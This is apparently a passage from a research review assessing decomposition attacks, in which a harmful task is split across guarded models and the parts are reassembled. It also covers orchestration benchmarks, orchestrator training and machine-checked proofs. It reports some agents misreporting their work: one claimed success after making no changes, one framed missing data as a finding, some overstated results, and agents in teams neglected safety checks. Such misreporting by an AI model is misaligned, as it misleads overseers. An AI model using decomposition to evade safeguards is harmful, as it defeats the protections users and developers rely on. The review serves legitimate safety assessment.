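In Glukhov and colleagues' formula, a person had to supply the structure *S*, the knowledge of how the parts fit together. In DecompBench, GPT-4o writes most of that knowledge into the order and wording of the instructions before the work begins, so the model does most of the integration while planning. This works when the attacker's goal is itself a change in a computer system, such as a false record. It helps much less when the attacker needs a new design or a result that must work outside the computer.

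The tasks were still difficult after being split. Among split tasks that an agent failed to complete, between 68% and 97% failed because the agent made mistakes in the work, and the rest failed because it refused. Agents misused the company's software, wrote the wrong values or produced unconvincing forgeries. In one task, each part depended on information from the part before. The agent misread a reply partway through and passed on the wrong value, which every later part then relied on. It reported success throughout, though the final checks found none of the required changes. Someone who understood the whole task might have noticed that the value made no sense.

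In 57% of 198 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini, the first mistake came in the last third of the parts. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that in ordinary multi-agent systems the error typically entered in the first fifth of the work and often lay in the plan. One reason for the difference may be that GPT-4o had set the plan before the agents started. But the researchers' list of eight causes of failure doesn't include a faulty split, so they may have counted some bad plans as bad execution.

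The most capable agents didn't do best. Claude Opus 5 completed 43% of the split tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68%. Opus 5 refused more often, which explains about a third of the gap. The rest comes from mistakes, which spoiled 43% of the tasks for Opus 5 and 26% for Haiku 4.5. After reading the records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed Opus 5's higher rate of mistakes to overthinking. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly fell behind GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran each of the larger models only once, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance alone. Completion rates in this test are evidently a poor measure of general ability.

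The results also fit the formula for independent parts only loosely. If a typical task has six parts and an agent completes 68% of tasks, each part should succeed about 94% of the time, and tasks with more parts should fail more often. Kothamasu and colleagues found no such consistent trend, though the longer tasks may have had easier parts.

DecompBench makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The researchers designed its tasks to split into harmless steps. On 365 tasks from an earlier benchmark without that design, three agents completed 30% to 33% of the tasks when given them whole and 45% to 51% when given them in pieces, a much smaller gain than on DecompBench's own tasks. GPT-4o also received a description of the company's systems before it planned the split, and the agents already had access to those systems, so the attacker resembles a well-informed employee more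 than an outsider. GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, planned the splits and helped to judge about a quarter of the checks, so its weaknesses could affect all three. A person agreed with 91% of a sample of its judgements.

Programming tasks are a stricter test of assembly because the parts have to run together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) screened 491 synthetic programming tasks, requesting each part only once. For 262 of the tasks (53%), they obtained parts that worked and assembled into a complete result.

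### The comparison with a skilled person

Models have taken over more of the planning than of the skilled person's other jobs. In Jones and colleagues' 2024 tests, a person still had to design the most successful split, but that one design was used for 300 tasks, and anyone could have reused it without the skill to invent it. By 2026 GPT-4o was planning a separate split for each of 253 tasks, after researchers had described the environment to it.

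Models had much less chance to show whether they could notice what was missing. The researchers chose tasks they had reason to believe were possible, and Brown and colleagues listed the possible answers in their test. A real attacker may not know whether the goal is achievable or what a finished result should contain.

The researchers also had an answer key, a list of checks or a judge, so they could tell which attempts had worked. An attacker using a process that succeeds half the time would have to identify the successes without that help. The agent that reported success after changing nothing would have misled an attacker who couldn't inspect the system, while an expert would have known where to look.

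In other respects, the tests understate what models can do. In the tests with text or code, the composer generally wrote its result only once. It couldn't run a program, read the error message and fix the fault, or ask a further question when the answers left a gap. People and current AI agents routinely do these things when they assemble something. Most of the composers were also small models that researchers had chosen because they were weak, so their failures provide little evidence of what a strong model would do.

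None of the five studies measured how well a person does the same work. Brown and colleagues treat a weak model as a rough substitute for a novice, but they didn't test any novices on the fragments. A direct test would give the same fragments to a model, a novice and an expert, and then try out what each one built. Without such a test, a completion rate of 68% can't be converted into a share of an expert's skill.

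## How well models orchestrate, and how far training improves them

The experiments on decomposition attacks mostly used weak composers and gave them little to integrate. Researchers have studied orchestration far more thoroughly in legitimate work, such as repairing software, searching the web and writing surveys of research. Those results also apply to attackers because the skills are largely the same. A model merging several reports has to notice missing figures and conflicting dates, whether the reports are about pensions or something dangerous. Some of the orchestrators tested on legitimate work are also open-weight models that an attacker could use.

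Honest work is easier to orchestrate, though, because the orchestrator can tell its workers the whole goal and they have no reason to refuse. An attacker's orchestrator has to hide the goal from guarded workers, which may still refuse some parts. A model will therefore probably orchestrate an attack less well than honest work of otherwise similar difficulty. So a low score on honest work is stronger evidence that a model would orchestrate attacks badly than a high score is that it would orchestrate them well.

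### One cycle of orchestration

Suppose a user asks for a comparison of pensions in six countries. The orchestrator plans the work, perhaps with one worker for each country, and then creates the workers. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a worker by its instruction, the background information it receives, the tools it may use and the model that runs it. The paper's orchestrator can only delegate a subtask to such a worker or finish with an answer.

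The background information an orchestrator gives its workers affects the result. Ruan and colleagues compared three policies on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The system got 86% right when workers received only an instruction, 84% when they received the orchestrator's entire history, and 96% when they received only the relevant parts. However, the scores reported for each difficulty level imply totals of 84%, 84% and 92%, a lead of four questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An attacker's orchestrator also has less freedom in what it shares, because background that would help a worker with safeguards may reveal the harmful purpose.

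Next the orchestrator collects the replies. In *Sage-A1.5* (2026), each worker returns its result with supporting evidence, an assessment of its own work and a list of remaining issues. If the worker on Danish pensions couldn't find the retirement age for women, that gap appears in the list, so the orchestrator doesn't have to detect it.

*DynaFlow* (2026) sorts integration methods into types, including pasting results together without comparing them, selecting one, taking a vote, comparing them explicitly, revising an earlier result and synthesising a new answer. Pasting would give the user six separate pension reports. Synthesis would mean noticing that one report measured pensions against gross wages and another against net wages, and then converting one of them. *MULTILOOP* (2026) includes failed integration in its list of ways that agents fail at complex searches. The agents find correct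 intermediate results, but the system leaves conflicting data unresolved or never joins the workers' separate data sets into one table.

The last step of *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) checks that the answer contains every item the user requested. When a decisive link is missing, the system keeps only the facts it can support with a quotation from a source, and makes a new plan around the gap. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets workers prompt a change of plan while they are still running, so the orchestrator doesn't have to wait for a worker to finish a job that has already gone wrong. Most of the composers in the attack experiments had no opportunity to replan.

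### Testing the orchestrator separately from its workers

When a team of models succeeds, the orchestrator may have coordinated it well or simply known the answer. *OrchBench* (2026) separates these explanations by scoring only the plan, in a simulation, which leaves integration largely untested. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) test the whole cycle, including integration. They bar the orchestrator from using tools or solving the task itself, and hide part of the task from it. Every orchestrator has the same six small, cheap models as workers.

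They call this arrangement an agent swarm, after a design in the technical report on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Earlier multi-agent systems typically had a fixed team with fixed roles. In a swarm, the orchestrator creates workers as needed, gives each a role, a model and tools, and runs many at once.

The test has 400 problems, 50 for each of eight tasks. Three tasks mainly test splitting: solving hard mathematics problems, answering questions about more than 24 documents, and downloading the right files from a simulated website full of near-duplicates. Three mainly test delegation: reviewing a scientific paper from several angles, tracing the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt in which the orchestrator stays at a base and directs scouts and carriers. The other two test integration: combining workers' drafts into a coherent survey article,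 and filling a large table from workers' web searches.

The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the ten orchestrators, and for the best of the six workers on its own.

| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Tracing failures | Writing surveys | Filling tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 40.6 | 7.1 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
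| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 40.4 | 5.0 | 42.6 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 40.3 | 4.0 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 40.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 25.2 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 11.3 |
| None (GPT-5-mini alone) | 24.4 | 1.0 | 33.4 | 6.3 |

Given the same workers, the best orchestrator scored twice as high as the worst. GPT-5.4's average of 50 combines tasks scored by counting correct answers with tasks graded by a language model, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 completed half the tasks.

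Qwen3-30B orchestrating six workers seems to do slightly better than GPT-5-mini alone, but only because of the mathematics problems. It scored 69% on them, although no worker scored more than 32% alone. The orchestrator could see these problems, so it may have worked out solutions and included them in its instructions. On the other seven tasks it averaged 18.9, while GPT-5-mini alone averaged 25.0. A weak orchestrator can thus do worse with six workers than one of those workers does alone. This matters for the attack experiments, because most of them used models of about this size or smaller to combine the answers.

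Only part of a good orchestrator's advantage comes from greater spending. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 when it wrote surveys alone, 31.3 when Gao and colleagues let it keep revising until it had spent as much as a swarm, and 40.5 when it orchestrated a swarm.

A language model read the record of each run and marked the orchestrator's splitting, delegation and integration. Integration consistently got the lowest marks, and weaker models did especially badly at it. To check the marks, a person scored 50 runs of each task, and the person's marks correlated with the model's at 0.73 to 0.79. The two therefore ranked runs similarly, but the model may still have marked integration more harshly than the other skills. Integration marks could also be low because a bad plan or bad replies left the orchestrator with less to integrate. Even so, they fell furthest on surveys and tables, the tasks that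 require the most integration, so integration is probably the weakest of the three skills, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

Kimi K2.5 delegates better than it integrates. It ran more workers at once than any other orchestrator and came second on both failure tracing and the treasure hunt, but on filling tables it scored about a third as much as Qwen3.5-397B. Gemini 3 Flash saved more time than Kimi did with fewer workers at once, because it arranged the work so that they spent less time waiting or repeating each other's work.

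The ten orchestrators don't include later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were used in DecompBench. The best current scores are probably higher, and these results don't show whether models now integrate results as well as they delegate.

### When several agents help, and how errors spread

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents performed anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than single agents. They have since extended the comparison to 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, across which teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%). Extra agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of the tasks, and to lower performance when it succeeded on more. In software repair, where most models exceeded 45% alone, every type of team did slightly worse than one agent.

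These comparisons held the total computing budget fixed, so adding agents left less computation for each one. An attacker can use a larger budget, and may have to split the task anyway.

The results on errors are more useful here because they compare ways of combining answers. In independent teams, the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, while in centralised teams an orchestrator compared them first. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how often teams failed.

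Failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63% and centralised teams on 54%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and the orchestrators prevented nearly all of that increase. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from several coordination measures at once, the amplification figure by itself had no clear effect.

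Comparing outputs mainly prevented the kinds of mistake that recomposition produces. Agents in centralised teams failed to use established information in 8.3% of cases and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 24.1% and 16.8% for agents in independent teams. Typically, 2.3% of the agents' text conflicted with what another agent had written in runs that succeeded, compared with 8.1% in runs that failed.

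On a web-search test, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three families of models. This appears to favour an attacker who has a weak orchestrator and strong workers, but a search question often needs little integration, since one good worker may find the entire answer. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers even outscored an all-strong team, 42% to 32%, but that result was an exception. Across 13 mixed teams on the same test, those with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model.

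### Training a small model to orchestrate

Other tests give the orchestrator a larger role. Ruan and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Flash as the worker and changed the orchestrator. On GAIA's 165 questions they found:

| Orchestrator | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 3 Flash alone) | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

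Replacing the small orchestrator with a strong one added 23 percentage points. The workers mattered nearly as much. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.0% when it was both orchestrator and worker, but 60.6% when it orchestrated Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On tasks like these, an attacker with excellent workers but a weak orchestrator would lose much of the possible gain.

Training closed half the gap between the two orchestrators. Ruan and colleagues recorded about 2,000 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash orchestrated, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate them. The trained model answered 19 more questions correctly. It also made 56% more attempts and cost nearly twice as much to run, so it learned partly to keep trying. Persistence is a real skill for an orchestrator, because one that stops early can't identify which pieces are missing.

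Imitation requires a better orchestrator to copy. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) instead used trial and error to train a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, as their Conductor. For each problem, the Conductor writes three lists with one entry per step: the worker, its instruction in ordinary language, and the earlier answers it may see. In one programming problem, the Conductor told one model to devise an efficient method and another to write the program after seeing the first model's reply. A plan can have up to five steps, and the last worker's output becomes the final answer.

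The reward was simple. A plan earned 0 if a program couldn't read the lists, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The Conductor wrote several plans for the same problem, and the training method scored each by comparing its reward *r* with the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Say four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes plans like the successful one (+1.41) more likely and plans like the unreadable one (−1.41) less likely. This requires only the right answer to the problem, so nobody has to explain what was good about the successful plan or mark its individual steps.

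Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with only 960 problems and 200 rounds. Early on, it gave workers sensible instructions but rarely had one check another's work. By the end, it used workers to plan, verify and refine, and it used more steps for harder problems. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to pick the same workers but performed worse, which the researchers attributed to its poorer instructions.

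The finished Conductor beat all its workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on all seven tests. It averaged 77.3, while GPT-5, the best worker, averaged 74.8. Its lead over the best worker on each test ranged from 0.35 to 2.7 points, and on one set of 500 mathematics problems the lead was two problems. In another comparison, on three tests and without the maximum computing budgets, the Conductor averaged 61.9 and the best worker 52.3. Coordination therefore seems to help more when the workers have room to improve.

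The original Conductor writes its whole plan before any worker starts, so it can't respond to a bad reply. Nielsen and colleagues trained another version that can read the result and write a new plan. This raised the average on the three tests only from 61.9 to 63.0, although the researchers limited it to fewer than twice as many worker calls as the original.

The Japanese company Sakana AI, where most of the Conductor's developers work, turned the method into a commercial product. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two orchestrators. Fugu sends each input to a single worker, while Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's approach with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu-Ultra's training problems include both single questions and long tasks with software tools. It scored higher than all three models on seven of eleven tests, tied with the best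 of them on one and scored below the best on three. Its largest lead was 4.7 points, on a programming test. Sakana AI used scores reported by the workers' developers where it could, so differences in testing may account for some of the smaller gaps.

Fugu-Ultra can also choose a different model for each question to combine the workers' replies. For a question about the rules of a video game, it had two workers answer separately and Gemini combine their answers. Both were partly wrong, and Gemini identified the correct part of each. On a problem in advanced geometry, two workers gave different values for a single integer, and GPT-5.5 resolved the disagreement by redoing the calculation. In a programming task, GPT-5.5 built a server and checked that it was running. Claude Opus 4.8 then found that the check had reached a leftover server instead.

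In those examples, models resolve a conflict, repair a partial answer and catch a false report of success, as a skilled person does during recomposition. But Sakana AI selected the examples to illustrate its product, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens. The gains were also small on a longer task, in which agents ran 123 successive experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average error over three runs was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

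### Integrating work that has no answer key

The small trained orchestrators succeed partly because they leave integration to stronger models. In the Conductor's plans, the last worker writes the answer, and the Conductor learned to use mostly its three strongest models as workers. In Fugu-Ultra's plans, too, a leading model usually combines the results. This is no disadvantage to an honest user, but an attacker in the usual threat model has to leave integration to the weaker, unguarded model. These experiments don't measure how well a 7-billion-parameter model would do it.

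SwarmBench is closer to the attacker's situation, since the orchestrator itself has to combine the replies. Small models did badly at it, and even GPT-5.4 scored below 50 on surveys and tables. So the Conductor's results are good evidence that planning and delegation can be learned with little training, but weak evidence that a small model can learn recomposition. In the formula for a working result, better instructions raise *p*, the reliability of each fragment, while *q* still depends on the model that puts the fragments together.

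The planning skill carries over to new problems. The Conductor hadn't trained on three of its seven tests, but it beat all its workers on those too. The three tests covered mathematics, programming and science, as did much of its training, so they weren't entirely new kinds of work. But even with dangerous material removed from its training data, a model can probably learn to orchestrate from harmless problems and apply some of that skill to harmful ones.

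Training by trial and error needs a way to score the result. A mathematics problem has a known answer and a program can be tested, but a survey article or a plan for work that nobody has done before has no answer key.

Even choosing between finished answers can be difficult. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, gave questions to seven small models that couldn't communicate, and tried many rules for choosing one of their answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, at least one model gave the right answer 78.5% of the time, but the best rule chose it only 43.3% of the time. Part of the gap arises because GPQA questions have four options, so when several models guess, at least one will often be right by luck. On competition mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, the figures were 85.4% and 79.4%. Adding models kept increasing the chance that at least one was right, but the accuracy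 of the chosen answer usually peaked with three or four models, because the extra ones also supplied consistent wrong answers. An orchestrator integrating open-ended work has the harder task of deciding which parts of several imperfect answers to keep.

Gao and colleagues tested a way to improve orchestrators without training. Their method, SwarmExp, has a language model read records of past runs and write general procedures, small practical tips and notes on what each worker is good at. The orchestrator then receives all of this with each new task. GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on surveys, from 38.7 to 41.6 on tables and from 10.0 to 16.4 on tracing failures.

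Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also improved 14 of 16 results for four other orchestrators. With them, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 52.4 on surveys, more than GPT-5.4 had scored without notes. Models therefore seem to be weak at integration partly because they lack know-how that a stronger model can write down and pass on. This would be worrying if it held for harmful work, because the tacit knowledge behind the recomposition bottleneck is supposed to be hard to put into words.

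But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The survey score averages factual consistency, writing quality and length, so advice about length alone could raise it. The past runs came from SwarmBench, so the notes may also contain hints that suit these particular problems. And notes from one task didn't reliably help with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote better surveys with notes from any of the other tasks tested, but its score on filling tables fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it used notes on answering questions about documents. An attacker facing an unfamiliar task would have no notes from earlier successes at that task.

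Developers are now training models directly for open-ended integration. One of the two families of orchestration tasks in *Sage-A1.5* is combining evidence from many sources into a research report. The orchestrator compares the workers' findings and orders further investigation where they leave gaps or disagree. It learns from recorded runs of a teacher model, much as Qwen3-8B learned from Gemini 3 Flash. This kind of imitation doesn't need an answer key, and it could bring smaller open-weight models closer to the best orchestrators. It is less likely to help them surpass those orchestrators, since a model that copies a teacher that integrates findings poorly will probably do so poorly too.

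## Why checking the result matters more than collecting the parts

An attacker who can reliably test the finished result can tolerate a composer that usually fails. If this is right, models should already be assembling large, complicated pieces of work in fields where testing is easy and reliable, and should do much worse where only an expert can judge the result. Research published in 2026 largely fits this prediction, although a good test was not enough by itself.

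### Mathematics that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A Lean proof must include every step, even those a proof for human readers would skip as obvious, which makes it laborious to write but easy to check.

Lean also makes a proved theorem safe to reuse. Suppose one agent proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. Another agent can prove the same for three even numbers by adding two of them, citing the theorem, then adding the third and citing the theorem again. Lean confirms that the new proof follows from the theorem's statement, so the second agent doesn't have to read or understand the earlier proof, or trust whoever wrote it. If someone later replaces the earlier proof with a shorter one, everything built on the theorem still holds.

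Parts of a Lean proof have to share their definitions, so a mismatch produces an error as soon as an agent tries to join them. Lean therefore checks whether the parts fit together as well as the parts themselves, which is much of what a skilled person does during recomposition. The customer who ordered machine parts from separate workshops had no such check to catch suppliers who assumed different voltages.

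Very long proofs depend on checking. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean version that uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each theorem independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%.

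Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, while mathematicians had expected it to take years. The agents wrote a statement for each intermediate theorem, posted it on a shared platform called Prove2Me, checked one another's statements and then proved them. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could see from the tree what remained unproved and what depended on it.

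In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They were writing Lean in those attempts too, so even a perfect checker wasn't enough to keep them coordinated. The shared tree solved this by recording much of what they had needed to remember about the whole task.

Lean rejects a faulty proof, but it can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, and an agent could waste days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a record of the run, shows that these reviews were fallible. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating that case. On the ninth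 day, agents discovered that a different statement was false, corrected it, and proved the whole branch that depended on it less than three hours later. Such mistakes could only waste time, because no false statement could have entered the finished proof.

Even in this project, the assembled proof had to be checked as a whole. The platform checked each proof separately against the statements it relied on, so two theorems that each assumed the other could both have passed. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent told the people following the project not to call it finished until someone had rechecked everything. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. One outside program then confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a separately written checker accepted every step.

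That last precaution was sensible because checkers have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a false proof that Lean accepted. Lean had two ways of evaluating the same text, and one treated it as empty while the other didn't. This contradiction could be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. An independently written checker is unlikely to contain the same bug.

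### A larger proof, with a hole in it

Two months later, Axiom Math released a Lean version of a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, much as the periodic table lists the elements. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the formalization was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

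The published articles were fragments written by different experts over decades, and nobody had ever checked by machine that they fitted together. Most of the errors Axiom found were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were departures from the published record that someone had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which other parts of the classification need. According to Huxiu, a step in a 1986 argument for the theorem fails for one group. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the classification, on a new theorem that closes the gap. The new theorem builds on an idea Solomon published in 1976.

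This is an advanced kind of recomposition, in which someone finds a part that doesn't fit and makes a replacement. The checker exposed the fault after 40 years but couldn't fix it, so Axiom still turned to two of the field's foremost experts.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Argument followed | Simplified version of Wiles's proof | The original published proof, with repairs |
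| Plan | Agents wrote the intermediate statements | Axiom gave the agents an initial blueprint |
| People during the work | Occasional comments on priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

People did less in the Fermat project than in Axiom's, but their work still mattered. A small team at Anthropic chose the goal, stated it in one line of Lean and started the run. They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, whose group had designed Prove2Me, sometimes told the agents which theorem to treat as urgent. People also recognised why the early attempts had failed and changed the scaffold, which may have been their most valuable contribution. Afterwards they arranged the independent checks. The agents also built on Lean's community library and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

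Axiom's project had far more staff. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. Such a team is very different from an attacker who lacks expertise. The Fermat project is a closer comparison because people gave so little mathematical guidance, although few attackers would have Anthropic's computing budget or a researcher who designs platforms for agents. Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and the same platform to produce a Lean proof of a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

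Progress has also been quick. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's newer model built a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time the August run took. The earlier proof was already public, which may have helped.

The agents in both projects had a published argument to follow, so they didn't have to work out from scratch how the parts fit together. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to lead the human effort to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But models can also use Lean on new mathematics. According to Anthropic, Claude has written Lean versions of many of its recent new results while still working on the proofs, and it seems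 to use the partial versions to check its own hypotheses.

Safe reuse also has practical limits. According to Claude's own assessment, quoted in Anthropic's record of the run, about two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat one from another file, because agents proved each part in isolation. Many of the famous theorems appear only in the special cases this proof needs. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. The remedy is to state results generally and keep them in one place. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a library of this kind. It covers a 7,500-page reference work on geometry, and people and agents can import its theorems directly into new proofs.

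Few harmful tasks have an automatic checker like Lean. Tasks done entirely on a computer come closest. In tests on simulated company networks, for example, it is easy to confirm whether an attack worked. A program that runs is still weaker evidence than a proof that checks, because the program may fail on an input nobody tried. The only way to test a plan for something that has never been done may be to carry it out, and failure can then set the attacker back or expose them.

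### Work that only an expert can judge

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. People grade the results by hand, to the standard they would expect of an employee. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

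One failure is especially relevant to recomposition. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing crashed, and the report would have looked complete to a reader who didn't ask why so many answers were missing, but an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up.

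Newer models did better in the November round, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

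That preference is a serious weakness in an orchestrator that has no outside test and must choose which version of a result to keep. If it tends to favour its own output, it may discard the best material it has, so further attempts and better fragments will improve the result less than they should.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw a similar divide within single projects. Agents worked on two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the divide makes sense. An agent can find and fix broken code because it produces an error message, while an experiment that runs perfectly but doesn't answer the question produces none.

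A measurable result doesn't always help either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a method for training models as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments to measure how much their methods improved a model. The best achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A checker can only choose among the ideas a model proposes, so if none is good enough, more attempts of the same kind won't change that.

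Reading the final report is a poor substitute for testing the work. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 papers written by AI agents. The researchers found integrity problems in 114 of them, and no paper met every criterion that scientists had set. An attacker who receives a polished plan from an orchestrator would likewise see only the finished document, and would know less than those reviewers.

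People can train another model to make some kinds of judgement. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models acting as judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. However, a fairly small open-weight model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The training examples came from thousands of experts, and an attacker would struggle to find experts willing to grade harmful plans.

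Adding agents doesn't guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

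The Fermat agents did review one another's statements, so agents don't always neglect checking. They also had a precise question to answer, whether a statement was true as written, and Lean would eventually expose a bad proof. Srinivasan and colleagues studied safety problems, which differ from ordinary mistakes, but the remedy probably works to some extent for ordinary mistakes too. If so, part of the weakness in checking comes from how people organise the agents, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

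Checkers may matter even more during training than during use. Trial-and-error training needs a way to score results, so models may do well in mathematics and programming partly because they have had better practice there. This makes it hard to say how much of the contrast with open-ended research comes from having a checker available when the model is used. Skills learned on checkable work could also spread to other work, and there is some sign of improvement where people judge the results. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, with people comparing the results to a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test was released. A client using that agent would still receive unacceptable work about five times in six,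 and would have to recognise which work was acceptable.

### When the test is a physical experiment

Physical work can be difficult to repeat even when there is a clear test of success. In the earlier example, a process that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, and a reliable final test identifies the success. Ten one-hour runs on a computer take less than a day, but ten three-week runs at a bench take about seven months if done one after another, and each may use up materials and equipment time.

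A failed experiment also gives less information than a failed program. When bread doesn't rise, the yeast may have been old, the water too hot or the kneading too short, and the loaf alone may not show which. An experienced baker notices that the dough feels wrong long before baking it, but a beginner doesn't know how it should feel and so can't report the problem to a model. The model then gives advice based on a description that leaves out the cause. Ten attempts by the same beginner are also far from independent, since the same clumsy technique can spoil them all.

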